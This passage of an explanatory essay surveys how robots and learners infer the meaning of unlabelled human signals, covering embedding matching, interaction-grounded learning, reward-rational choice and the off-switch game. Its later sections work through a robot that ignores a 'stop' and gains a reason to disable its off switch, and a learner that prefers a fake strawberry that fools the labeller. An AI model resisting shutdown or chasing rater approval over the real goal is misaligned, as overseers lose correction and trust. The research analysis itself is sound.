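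This result depends on n having no upper limit and on allowing no mistakes. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M in about 20 questions by repeated halving. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect those to be harder because words like "that" depend on the situation as well as the text. The theorem would still hold if the values stood for what speakers intend, but it is fairly unlikely to matter for a robot that only has to work in ordinary kitchens.

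### Ten worlds with the same pictures

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) presents a more troubling construction, because it has only ten possibilities and allows unlimited data. The learner sees a picture of a handwritten digit, chooses a label from 0 to 9, and then receives a second picture as feedback. Nobody tells it which feedback pictures mean approval.

In their basic experiment, a picture of a 1 follows a correct label and a picture of a 0 follows a wrong one. Sorting these pictures by shape gives two groups. If the learner chooses labels at random, it is right one time in ten, so about a tenth of the pictures are 1s. A learner that knows its random guesses are usually wrong can infer that the smaller group means approval.

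Xie and colleagues then describe ten worlds in which this doesn't work. In world i, approval is a picture of the digit i, and disapproval is a picture of any of the other nine digits, each equally likely. Under random labels,

P(the picture shows i) = 1/10 × 1 = 1/10

P(the picture shows j) = 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10, for each other digit j

Every digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in every world. A clustering method could sort the pictures perfectly into ten equal piles, but nothing would indicate which pile means approval. Since the pictures are the same in all ten worlds, the method has to score the digits the same way in each.

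Suppose the method gives the digit 0 the lowest score. In world 0, a picture of a 0 means approval, so a system that maximises the score will avoid approval. It gets every label wrong, even though a system that knew the code could get them all right. If the method gives all ten digits the same score, the system has nothing to learn from. Collecting more pictures doesn't help, because the proof assumes an infinite supply.

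The proof covers methods that look only at the feedback pictures. The worlds can be distinguished if the record also includes what the learner saw and which label it chose, because in world 3 the 3s follow correct labels. Xie and colleagues' algorithm uses this fuller record and makes some further assumptions.

### How correlations shift the odds

Armstrong's reply to Quine starts from the fact that people's words come from living in the world they talk about. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and another word, "snark", probably means "fur". A listener can infer the likelier meaning of "gavagai" without seeing a rabbit, from how often the two words occur together. If "snark" turns up nearly every time "gavagai" does, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit", and if "snark" almost never does, "cooked meal" is more likely.

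Suppose speakers mention fur 90% of the time when they mention a rabbit and 10% of the time when they mention a meal (invented numbers). If "snark" means fur and accompanies four out of five uses of "gavagai", the odds that "gavagai" means "rabbit" rather than "meal" increase by a factor of (0.9/0.1)⁴ × (0.1/0.9) = 729.

The calculation takes the meaning of "snark" for granted. If "snark" could equally well mean "steam", which goes with meals 90% of the time and with rabbits 10% of the time, there are four combinations to compare:

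| "Gavagai" | "Snark" | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Fur | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| Meal | Steam | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| Rabbit | Steam | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Meal | Fur | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The correlation almost rules out two combinations but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Learning what either word means would therefore settle the meaning of the other. This kind of ambiguity is much less likely in a real language, which has thousands of words, because a wrong reading of one word has to fit with the readings of all the rest.

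Armstrong also uses the shared world to explain why a short text can be enough to decipher the Linear A encyclopaedia. A key that turned a random string as long as the encyclopaedia into facts about the world would have to contain those facts itself.

### Matching two systems without a dictionary

The best evidence that relations alone can be enough comes from software that translates between two codes without having seen any translated examples. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. But two such models can give the same sentence completely unrelated vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that converts one model's vectors into the other's.

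They gave it a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages, so that no passage appeared on both sides. The program passes vectors from both models through a shared middle space. Training then pushes it toward four things:

- A network that tries to tell converted vectors from genuine ones should fail.
- A vector that goes into the middle space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
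- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Two texts should be about as similar after conversion as they were before.

The last requirement is that the conversions preserve the relations between texts. When Jha and colleagues removed it for one pair of models, the conversions became no better than chance. Removing the third requirement made them almost as bad.

Vec2vec was tested by converting a text's vector and finding the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the target model. The table gives some of the best and worst results. All of these models embed text, but CLIP was trained partly on images.

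| Conversion | Nearest vector is the right one | Average rank of the right one (1 is perfect, about 4,096 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR, general text | 99% | 1.2 |
| E5 to GTR, general text | 82% | 2.6 |
| E5 to GTR, medical records | 1% | 1,030 |
| GTE to CLIP, general text | 0% | 3,233 |

Training was also unreliable. When the two models had different designs, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 when they were related. The published scores come from the best of several runs. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1% with 10,000.

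Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a simpler and steadier method that shows more clearly where the information comes from. It groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and records how similar every cluster is to every other. This gives two tables of similarities, S^A and S^B, with their rows in unrelated orders. The program looks for the reordering π of the second table that fits the first one best, which means the π that maximises

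Σ S^A(i, j) × S^B(π(i), π(j)), summed over all pairs of clusters i and j

Dar's method then uses the matched clusters as reference points for converting everything else. With a sample of 60,000 texts, it reached 96% converting from E5 to GTR. It ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

Dar conjectures that the similarities between clusters are enough to determine the match uniquely, and calls this assumption non-trivial. It held well for these models, but the test was easy in some respects, because the models all learned from human text for similar purposes and both samples in each experiment came from the same collection.

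A successful match also only translates one code into another. It tells a learner what the signals refer to only if the learner already knows what one of the codes refers to, as someone trying to read Linear A does with English. For a robot, the known code would be its own record of what happens in the kitchen, which helps only if the robot divides the kitchen into things in roughly the way the person does.

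### Two warning calls

A small example shows when matching by relations works. A robot has recordings of a cook who speaks an unknown language. The cook has two warning calls, "ka!" and "mo!", and follows each with either "tiri" or "sulo". The robot's sensors have also logged dangers in the same kitchen, but on different days, so nothing pairs a particular call with a particular danger. Suppose the robot already knows that the calls name dangers and the words after them name places. In 100 warnings and 100 logged dangers, it counts the following:

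| | + "tiri" | + "sulo" | | | At the stove | At the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ka!" | 40 | 10 | | Hot pan | 40 | 10 |
| "Mo!" | 10 | 40 | | Loose knife | 10 | 40 |

Every count on the left matches its counterpart on the right if "ka!" means the pan and "tiri" means the stove, but also if "ka!" means the knife and "tiri" means the sink. The calls are equally common and their contexts mirror each other, so swapping both calls and both places leaves all the numbers unchanged. Even with a million warnings in the same proportions, the robot couldn't choose between these two readings. It can only rule out the two mixed readings, such as "ka!" for the pan and "tiri" for the sink.

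Dar's formula implies the general rule that if some swap of the items leaves every relation between them unchanged, then every match has another that fits equally well. A single known pair can show which match is right. If the robot once sees the cook touch the stove and say "tiri", it can work out the rest.

Uneven counts can also show which reading is correct. Suppose hot pans are at the stove 55 times and at the sink 5 times, and loose knives are at the stove 10 times and at the sink 30 times. If the cook's words follow the same pattern, only the correct reading matches these counts, and 100 warnings favour it over the mirrored reading by about 120 million to one.

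That confidence depends on the cook mentioning each danger as often as it occurs. Suppose the cook mentions only 9 of the 55 hot pans at the stove, because anybody can see them, and mentions every other danger. The counts for the four phrases become 9, 5, 10 and 30. A robot that still assumes the cook reports everything will prefer the mirrored reading by about 10,000 to one, and will look for a knife when it hears about a pan. So lopsided relations help only if the learner is right about how the person produces the signals.

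The relations among signals must also have the same source as the relations among the things they refer to. Some handwritten digits look more alike than others, as a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1. These similarities don't help in Xie and colleagues' ten worlds, because nothing about approval makes it resemble a 3.

### Whether language models' words refer

Language models trained only on text learn from form alone, and philosophers disagree about whether their words refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that they may well refer. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. For example, a student who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by name, because other people's use of the name traces back to him. The text a language model trains on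 has a similar history, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model cannot grasp that history.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies by drawing on Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. According to Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name from other people must intend to use it for the same thing they do. If language models have no intentions, they can't borrow a name's reference. The dispute then depends on whether a model can have intentions, which the history of its training text doesn't settle.

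*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that the appeal to history is powerful, but objects that it risks making reference look too thin, as if it were only a line from the model's output back through the training data to a person and then to an object. It also describes a more demanding proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière, which doesn't require direct contact with the world but sets two conditions. The model's internal states must carry information about the world through the right causal connections, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

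Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree and propose a list of checks instead of a yes-or-no test. For the request "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", these include whether the whole phrase picks out the right mug in a given kitchen, whether it still does when the lighting changes or the speech recogniser garbles a word, and whether success at such tasks shaped the system's internal states. They conclude that text-only models do fairly well on language tasks but have not been selected for success at tasks in the world.

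All of these positions are compatible with a model learning a great deal from text. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it far from obvious that such models could come to understand language on their own, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

For preference learning, the history of a word matters less than what training selects for, because selection has more bearing on what a system does. The program that predicts the cook's shouts by counting also produces the word "hot!", and its recordings go back to a real person and a real pan, but it can't use that history to find the pan. Training selects a reward model's internal states for predicting ratings. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, there is a fair case that those states have the function of tracking ratings, even where the raters meant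 to approve of something else, such as a correct answer.

### What the cook wants done about the pan

Even if the robot learns that "ka! tiri" refers to a hot pan at the stove, it still doesn't know what the cook wants. The call could be a warning to stay away, or a message that the pan is ready and somebody should bring the onions. Both readings have the same referent but imply opposite actions.

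The recordings may contain evidence about this. If people usually step back after the call, it is probably a warning. But they might step back because they are afraid of the cook, or because the cook needs room to work. The form of the signals narrowed the possible readings of the four words to two, and seeing the cook touch the stove once was enough to choose between them. To find out which outcome the cook wants, we instead need to see how the cook responds when somebody brings the onions and when somebody moves the pan. The recordings show this only if somebody happened to do both.

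## Learning what unlabelled signals mean by acting and watching the response

A robot that is able to act can reach for the onions or the pan itself and listen to how the cook reacts, rather than waiting for someone else to bring the cook the onions or take the pan off the heat. But the cook reacts in the same unknown language as "ka! tiri", so the robot can't learn the task from the reactions until it understands them, and understanding them requires knowing the task.

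Engineers usually avoid this problem by fixing the accepted signals in advance, or by holding a calibration session in which the person produces examples of each signal on request. In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, the system starts with some signs it already knows and uses them to learn new ones. *Robot learning simultaneously a task and how to interpret human instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) removed the need for known signs. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) developed a more general version of the method.

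### Labelling the same reactions under each task

The method needs a list of possible tasks that includes the one the person has in mind. It also assumes that the person and the robot share a set of meanings, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and that the person expresses each meaning in roughly the same way every time. The robot doesn't need to be told which sounds go with which meaning.

Each task on the list implies what the person meant at every step. If the cook wants the onions in the pan, the sound the cook made when the robot reached for them meant "correct". If the cook wants the pan off the heat, the same sound meant "incorrect". So the robot can label its whole history once for each task. Under the true task, the sounds labelled "correct" should resemble one another, and so should the sounds labelled "incorrect", whereas a wrong task puts both kinds of sound under the same label.

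Suppose the cook does want the onions in the pan. The robot makes six moves and measures the pitch of the short sound that follows each one (invented numbers):

| Robot's move | Pitch of the reaction | Label if the cook wants the onions | Label if the cook wants the pan off the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Picks a spoon up off the floor | 310 Hz | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Puts a dirty plate on the clean pile | 190 Hz | Incorrect | Incorrect |
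| 3. Reaches for the pan | 200 Hz | Incorrect | Correct |
| 4. Reaches for the onions | 300 Hz | Correct | Incorrect |
| 5. Reaches for the pan again | 180 Hz | Incorrect | Correct |
| 6. Reaches for the onions again | 320 Hz | Correct | Incorrect |

A simple test is to hide one label at a time and guess it from the reaction closest in pitch. The guess is right all six times with the onion labels and wrong all six times with the pan labels. For example, the pan labels mark the 310 Hz sound as "correct" but its neighbours at 300 and 320 Hz as "incorrect". So the robot learns that the cook wants the onions and, at the same time, that a high sound means "correct".

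Counting right guesses isn't quite enough. Suppose the list has a third task, "keep still", under which all six moves were incorrect. A robot that always guessed "incorrect" would never be wrong under that task. The score that Grizou and colleagues use avoids this problem because it measures how probable the sounds are given the labels. If we fit one bell curve to the sounds under each label, the onion labels make the six sounds about 118,000 times as probable as the pan labels do, and about 166,000 times as probable as the "keep still" labels do, because "keep still" needs a single wide curve to cover sounds from 180 to 320 Hz.

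With so few sounds, a flexible model could fit almost any labelling. Grizou and colleagues therefore score each signal using a model trained on all the others:

P(history | task) ≈ the product over all steps i of p(eᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, task, θ₋ᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the person's signal at step i, sᵢ is the situation and aᵢ is the robot's move. θ₋ᵢ is a model of what each meaning sounds like, fitted to every signal except the i-th using that task's labels. The full formula also accounts for how often the model confuses one meaning with another. A more standard calculation, which averages over all possible sound models, failed to recover the task when the two kinds of signal overlapped.

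Once one task beats every other candidate by a set margin, the robot carries it out. It can then treat that task's labels as true, so it starts the next task with reactions that are already labelled and learns faster.

### Tasks that mirror each other

Without the first two moves, the robot couldn't choose between the onions and the pan, however many times it repeated moves 3 to 6. Under the onion labels, high sounds mean "correct" and low sounds mean "incorrect", while the pan labels reverse these meanings and separate the sounds just as cleanly.

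If the robot had made only the first two moves, it would have learned that a high sound means "correct" but nothing about the task. To learn what the sounds mean, it needs moves that would get the same feedback under every task. To learn which task is right, it needs moves whose feedback would depend on the task. Grizou and colleagues show this in a T-shaped world with seven positions, where the goal is at one end of the crossbar or the other. A move along the crossbar is correct for one goal and wrong for the other, while a move up or down the trunk is either correct for both or wrong for both.

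This affects how the robot should explore. If it already understood the reactions, it would learn most from moves that are right for one task and wrong for another. Since it doesn't, it should sometimes make a move that is clearly right or clearly wrong, to hear what the person sounds like. The planner that Grizou and colleagues built handles both situations with one measure. For each possible move, it predicts the next signal under each candidate task, and it favours moves where the predictions differ. After moves 3 to 6, the robot would expect a high sound under both tasks if it reached for the onions again, so it would learn nothing from doing so. If it picked up the spoon, it would expect a high sound under the onion task and a low one under the pan task.

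The robot cannot tell some pairs of tasks apart, whatever it does. If it can only reach for the pan or the onions, and every move that is right under one task is wrong under the other, then any history of moves and signals fits both tasks, with the signals' meanings swapped. To tell them apart, the robot needs other information, such as the meaning of one signal or a reason to expect "incorrect" more often than "correct". The robot also cannot distinguish two tasks that give the same label to every available move. This does no harm until the robot gains a move that is right under one task and wrong under the other.

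### Speech and brain signals

According to Grizou, the first demonstration used a pick-and-place robot that had to identify which arrangement of cubes the user had in mind. The user spoke to it in unlabelled words. Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, reports that a machine could learn a new task and the meaning of noisy signals at the same time, and reuse those meanings to learn further tasks faster. The signals could be feedback ("correct") or guidance ("go left").

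Brain signals are a harder test because scalp electrodes pick up a lot of noise and the signals vary over time and between people. Brain-computer interfaces therefore usually need a calibration session for each user. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), four people watched an agent move around a virtual world while the system read their brain responses to its moves. The agent reached their targets without calibration. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested the same idea with eight people in a grid task and found that control was usable from the start. Comparisons with simulations and earlier results suggested that it worked about as well as with standard calibration.

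These are small groups, and in every case the researchers supplied a short list of tasks that was certain to include the right one. A method that picks the most consistent task from a list will pick one even if the person wants none of them. It may also struggle with people who change how they express themselves, for example because they get tired or annoyed with the machine.

### Interaction-grounded learning

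Interaction-grounded learning does not require a list of tasks. In each round, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives some feedback, such as a gesture or a brain recording. The round also has a reward of 1 or 0, which the learner never sees. The learner has to choose both a policy, which is a rule for picking actions, and a decoder, which estimates the reward from each piece of feedback as a number between 0 and 1.

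Xie and colleagues choose the policy and decoder that give the highest decoded reward after subtracting the decoded reward of a policy that they know to be poor, such as choosing at random. Without the subtraction, a decoder that outputs 1 for everything would score highest, and the learner would learn nothing. Subtracting reduces that decoder's score to 1 − 1 = 0.

To see what this difference measures, let V(policy) be the fraction of rounds in which a policy earns the hidden reward. Let m₁ be the decoder's average output when the reward is 1, and m₀ its average output when the reward is 0. If the feedback depends only on the reward, m₁ and m₀ are the same whichever policy is acting. The decoded reward of the chosen policy is then

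V(policy) × m₁ + (1 − V(policy)) × m₀

and that of the poor policy is

V(bad) × m₁ + (1 − V(bad)) × m₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(V(policy) − V(bad)) × (m₁ − m₀)

The learner can estimate this product from its observations, even though it can't observe either factor. For a fixed decoder with m₁ greater than m₀, a better policy always gets a higher score.

The product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if the decoder mistakes disapproval for approval and the policy seeks it out. The table shows what each reading scores if the learner learns it perfectly and exactly one action is right in each situation:

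| Number of actions | V(bad), choosing at random | Right reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With ten actions, the correct reading fits clearly better than the others, even in the ten digit worlds that could not be distinguished by sorting the feedback pictures. With two actions, the readings tie, for the same reason that the robot couldn't choose between the pan and the onions.

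The method relies on three assumptions:

1. The feedback carries information about the reward.
2. Given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action.
3. Random actions rarely earn the reward. More precisely, the right reading has to score more than V(bad), which is the most that the reversed reading can reach.

The learner also needs enough data, because with too little it could settle on the reversed reading by chance. The online version of the algorithm therefore starts with a period of purely random actions, which lasted 4,000 rounds in the experiment.

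Xie and colleagues tested the method on their basic digit-labelling task, where a picture of a 1 means approval and a 0 means disapproval. They compared it with a learner that saw the reward for each guess and with one that saw the correct labels. These are averages over 16 runs with 60,000 examples each:

| What the learner saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feedback pictures only | 82.2% |
| The reward for each guess | 85.6% |
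| The correct labels | 90.6% |

Results for the first two learners varied by more than four percentage points from run to run, so the gap between them is small by comparison. The experiment satisfies all three assumptions by design, so it shows that the method works when they hold, but not how often people's signals satisfy them.

### Feedback that contains the action

The second assumption is the most restrictive. It is plausible for a smart speaker whose owner has a few favourite words for approval and annoyance, but less so for the cook, who might sound more alarmed by the robot's mistakes near the stove than by those near the sink.

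Researchers can't simply drop the assumption. If the feedback only repeats the situation and the action, the learner gets no new information, so any algorithm that succeeds in one environment fails in another with identical observations. Later versions therefore weaken part of the assumption and add something else to compensate.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) considers a person with a brain implant who thinks of a number. The machine displays a guess, and the implant records the person's response. The recording depends on both the number the person sees and whether they judge it to be right.

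The original objective can fail badly on feedback like this. Suppose there are ten numbers, and the feedback is the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right. A policy that always guesses right produces each feedback number one time in ten, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder. But a policy that always displays 1, with a decoder that takes a 1 for approval, scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because nine guesses in ten are wrong and bring back a 1. (The paper pairs this policy with a decoder that takes a 2 for approval and gives a score of 0.9, which seems to be a slip, since that pair scores 0. The conclusion still holds.)

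The 2022 method trains two functions separately for each action, one that predicts the reward from the situation and one that decodes it from the feedback. The two functions are trained to agree on real rounds and to disagree when the feedback is shuffled between rounds. This sorts the feedback for each action into two kinds but doesn't show which kind is approval. To tell which is which, the learner has to know whether each action is right more or less than half the time under some baseline policy. The method also still requires that the feedback not depend on the situation once the action and the reward are given.

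Xie and colleagues turned 271 standard classification datasets into tasks in which the feedback contained both the action and the reward. The new method averaged 36% accuracy, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the reward directly. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method reached 50%. The 2021 method averaged 16% over all the datasets, less than the 25% from always choosing the same action.

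They also simulated the number-guessing task with three digits, using software based on real brain scans. The new method identified the number correctly 89% of the time with 1% noise in the feedback, and 64% of the time with 10% noise. The 2021 method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. No live participants took part, so real brain recordings may be harder.

### Feedback that differs between people

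One viewer may finish the films they like, while another stops them halfway and adds them to a list. A decoder that applies the same rule to everyone will misread at least one of these viewers. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) allows the feedback to depend on the situation, including who the person is, but assumes that, given the situation and the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the action.

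The method first chooses actions at random and trains a model to infer each action from the situation and the feedback. If only one action in ten is right, approval identifies the action, while disapproval leaves nine equally likely. So when the model can identify the action confidently, the feedback was probably approval, whatever form this person's approval takes.

This requires approval to be scarce. For each person, the average expected reward across all actions must be less than one half, and at least one action must be good enough to stand out. With a perfect model, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so a policy that maximises the estimate also maximises the true reward.

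Zhang and colleagues tested this with digits too. The learner saw a picture of the digit one above the true label after a right guess and one below it after a wrong guess. A picture of a 4 therefore meant approval if the true label was 3 and disapproval if it was 5. Their better algorithm reached 90.3% accuracy, although this isn't directly comparable with the 82.2% from 2021 because the 2024 learner used more powerful neural networks.

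In a second test, the learner chose among five answers to each of 20,000 questions and received a written reaction. A stronger language model had written one of the answers and a much weaker one the other four. The stronger model also wrote the reactions, following instructions to play a satisfied or dissatisfied user. The learner's average reward rose as it trained, but because the reactions were simulated, the test shows little about how well the method would work with the vaguer and more varied reactions of real people.

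### Tasks with several steps

All of these methods assume that feedback follows each action. But a language-model assistant might ask a question, look something up and write an answer before the user reacts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 method to this case. It assumes that the reward depends on the situation, the final state and the action taken there. It also assumes that, given the situation, the final state and the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on that last action or on how the learner reached the final state.

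The learner first practises reaching each possible final state and ignores those it can rarely reach. In the others, it acts at random and learns to recognise approval by guessing its own action, as before. Then it uses the decoded rewards to plan whole sequences. Because of the extra exploration, the guaranteed limit on lost reward over T attempts grows in proportion to T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for single-step tasks. For a million attempts, the limits are about 32,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

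In an artificial three-step task, the learner reached an average reward of about 0.7, where the best possible is 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, each with a clarifying question and a booking, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

The extension has trouble with states where every action earns the same expected reward. The feedback there doesn't help the learner identify its action, so it can't tell whether the state is good or bad. Zhang and colleagues argue that a designer has to supply the value of such states, for example 0 for a conversation stuck on "I don't know". The kitchen with the cook shut outside could be a state like this. Nobody reacts to anything the robot does there, so it can't learn from reactions that the cook objects to being shut out. A designer would have to give that state a low value in advance.

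### Scoring an interface by mutual information

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, remove both the list of tasks and the feedback. They study interfaces that translate a person's raw signals, such as hand movements or eye gaze, into the actions of a computer or robot. When an interface is intuitive, people's commands should be less noisy, whatever they are trying to do. The score for an interface is therefore the mutual information between the person's commands and the changes that follow:

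score = I(command; change of state)

Suppose a person makes two gestures equally often to move a cursor left or right. The score is 1 bit if the gesture always determines the direction and 0 if the cursor moves at random.

To check whether this score reflects how well people can use an interface, Reddy and colleagues examined 540,000 examples of people typing, playing video games and controlling simulated robots with keyboards or eye gaze. The average rank correlation between the score and success at the task was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the two always put interfaces in the same order. The score is therefore a useful hint about which interfaces work, but many of its rankings would still be wrong.

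They then used the score to train interfaces from scratch. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the researchers had distorted, and one expert played the game Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. In both cases, the system learned a usable interface with less than 30 minutes of human participation, without being told what the person was trying to do.

As in the mirrored tasks, mutual information doesn't distinguish a correct mapping from a reversed one. A cursor that always goes left when the person gestures right also scores 1 bit. The method can rely on people to adapt to such a cursor, because they can see where it goes. The person and the machine then settle on a shared code, which may not be the one the person started with. This is fine for a mouse, but it would be a poor way to learn what "hot!" means, because the cook shouldn't have to discover by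 trial and error what the robot does when they shout it.

### What the learner has grounded

Interaction gives the robot information that recordings don't. If it starts to steer the cook towards the door, the cook will probably object, which is evidence that the goal isn't just to make the shouting stop. But the cook's reaction is still a signal at the end of a causal chain, and with these methods the robot mostly learns which signals express approval.

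Interaction-grounded learning even favours the downstream reading of the strawberry example. Suppose a machine chooses among ten objects, including one strawberry and one plastic fake that always fools the labeller. If the hidden reward is "a real strawberry", the second assumption fails, because the labeller sounds pleased about the fake and displeased about a banana, although both have a reward of 0. If the hidden reward is "the labeller approves", the assumption holds exactly. A random choice then earns approval two times in ten, so the strawberry and the fake both score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a learner that has decoded the labeller's sounds perfectly has no reason to prefer the real strawberry.

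The consistency method can do better if the designers include "fetch a real strawberry" but not "fetch something the labeller believes is a strawberry" in the list of tasks. But then the designers have chosen the referent, and the method only works out which sounds go with it. If both tasks are on the list, the labeller's reaction to a convincing fake will count as evidence for the wrong one.

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a robot that learns what a teacher's gestures mean while it learns a task. Unlike the system of Grizou and colleagues, it learns from a reward function or a person's explicit "correct" and "wrong" feedback. If it receives the same gesture in several situations and turning left works well in all of them, it learns that the gesture means "turn left" and applies that meaning in new situations.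 In simulation and on a real robot, this sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals needed.

Najar and colleagues define the meaning of an instruction signal as the action it refers to. That is reasonable for "turn left". Under this definition, though, the kitchen robot might learn that "hot!" means "pull your arm back", because pulling back was the right response every time its arm came near the stove. If the cook later shouts "hot!" while the robot is holding a hot dish over the cook's hands, pulling back could drag the dish across them. To choose a better movement, the robot would need to know that the shout was about the dish.

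## Modelling how each kind of signal is produced

A robot that takes "hot!" to mean "pull your arm back" has linked the shout to the wrong thing, and hearing more shouts won't correct the mistake. Jeon and colleagues ask designers to write down the link explicitly for each kind of signal, so that the robot can apply the noisy-choice rule to all of them. They call this approach **reward-rational choice**.

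The designer supplies two things for each kind of signal. One is the set of options C that the person chose from. The other is a **grounding function** ψ, which maps each option to the course of events it stands for. The robot needs ψ because a reward function scores courses of events, and a word or a push has no score of its own. The noisy-choice rule for a signal c is then

P(c | reward function r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over all options c′ in C

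The table applies this to six kinds of signal. "The plan" is what the robot is doing and will do if nobody intervenes. σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every course of action the person could have shown | Itself | exp(β × r(demonstration)) / Σ exp(β × r(alternative)) |
| Comparison | The two courses of action on offer | Itself | σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) |
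| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The plan, bent smoothly to pass through the point the push leads to | exp(β × r(bent plan)) / Σ exp(β × r(plan bent by another push)) |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do | P(+1) = σ(β × [r(done) − r(expected)]) |
| Spoken command | Every command in the robot's repertoire | A random pick from the courses of action that comply | exp(β × average r of complying actions) / Σ of the same for other commands |
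| "Stop" | "Stop" and silence | "Stop": stand still from now on. Silence: the plan | σ(β × [r(standing still) − r(plan)]) |

In the row for reward and punishment, what the robot learns depends heavily on the grounding. Suppose the robot clears ten plates and the cook, who expected twelve, presses the punishment button, which sends a −1. A robot that takes the −1 literally learns that clearing ten plates is bad. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations, so they ground the −1 in the expected behaviour. The robot then learns only that clearing twelve plates would have been better than clearing ten.

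### The designer supplies the referent

Bayes' rule takes ψ, the link between the signal and the world, as given and does not check it. If a designer grounds the strawberry labeller's button press in "something that looks like a strawberry is on the pedestal", the robot will learn, with growing confidence, how much the labeller values things that look like strawberries.

A grounding can also be roughly right but omit the option the person has in mind. Suppose the robot is lowering a hot dish towards the cook's hands and the cook says "stop", meaning "take that away". Under the grounding in the table, the robot correctly infers that standing still is better than continuing, so it holds the dish where it is. The model doesn't include taking the dish away as an option, so the robot can't treat "stop" as evidence for it.

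The row for spoken commands is the hardest to fill in. Interpreting "avoid the rug" requires working out which courses of action avoid the rug, and Jeon and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that their formula doesn't solve.

### What one "stop" does

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to reach past the stove for a plate. It estimates that carrying on is worth +2 with probability 0.8, because the cook wants the plates cleared, and −4 with probability 0.2, because its arm may be too close to the pan. Halting is worth 0. Before anyone speaks, carrying on has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.8, so the robot carries on.

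Then the cook says "stop". If carrying on is really worth v, the formula gives

P("stop" | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × v))

Bayes' rule then gives these results for two values of β:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stop" if carrying on is worth +2 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "stop" if carrying on is worth −4 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Probability of −4 after hearing "stop" | 0.67 | 0.25 |
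| Expected value of carrying on after hearing "stop" | −2.0 | +0.5 |

With β = 1, the robot halts. With β = 0.1, it correctly recognizes the word and identifies what it refers to, but only slightly raises its estimate of the risk from the pan and still reaches past the stove. The robot starts halting at a β of about 0.26.

A robot could reasonably infer a low β, for example in a house where a child likes to shout "stop" and watch the robot's arm freeze. If the robot uses one β for the whole household, it will also give less weight to the cook's warnings.

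### The off-switch game

A robot that expects to ignore "stop" also has a reason to prevent people from stopping it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists the robot's three moves: act at once, switch itself off, or let the person choose between allowing the action and switching the robot off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch.

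With the kitchen numbers, acting at once is worth +0.8 and switching off is worth 0. The value of letting the cook decide depends on the cook:

- A cook who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is worth +2 and prevents it when it is worth −4, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = +1.6.
- A cook with β = 1 makes occasional mistakes, and the value is about +1.4.
- A cook with β = 0.1 often stops good actions and allows bad ones, and the value is about +0.56.

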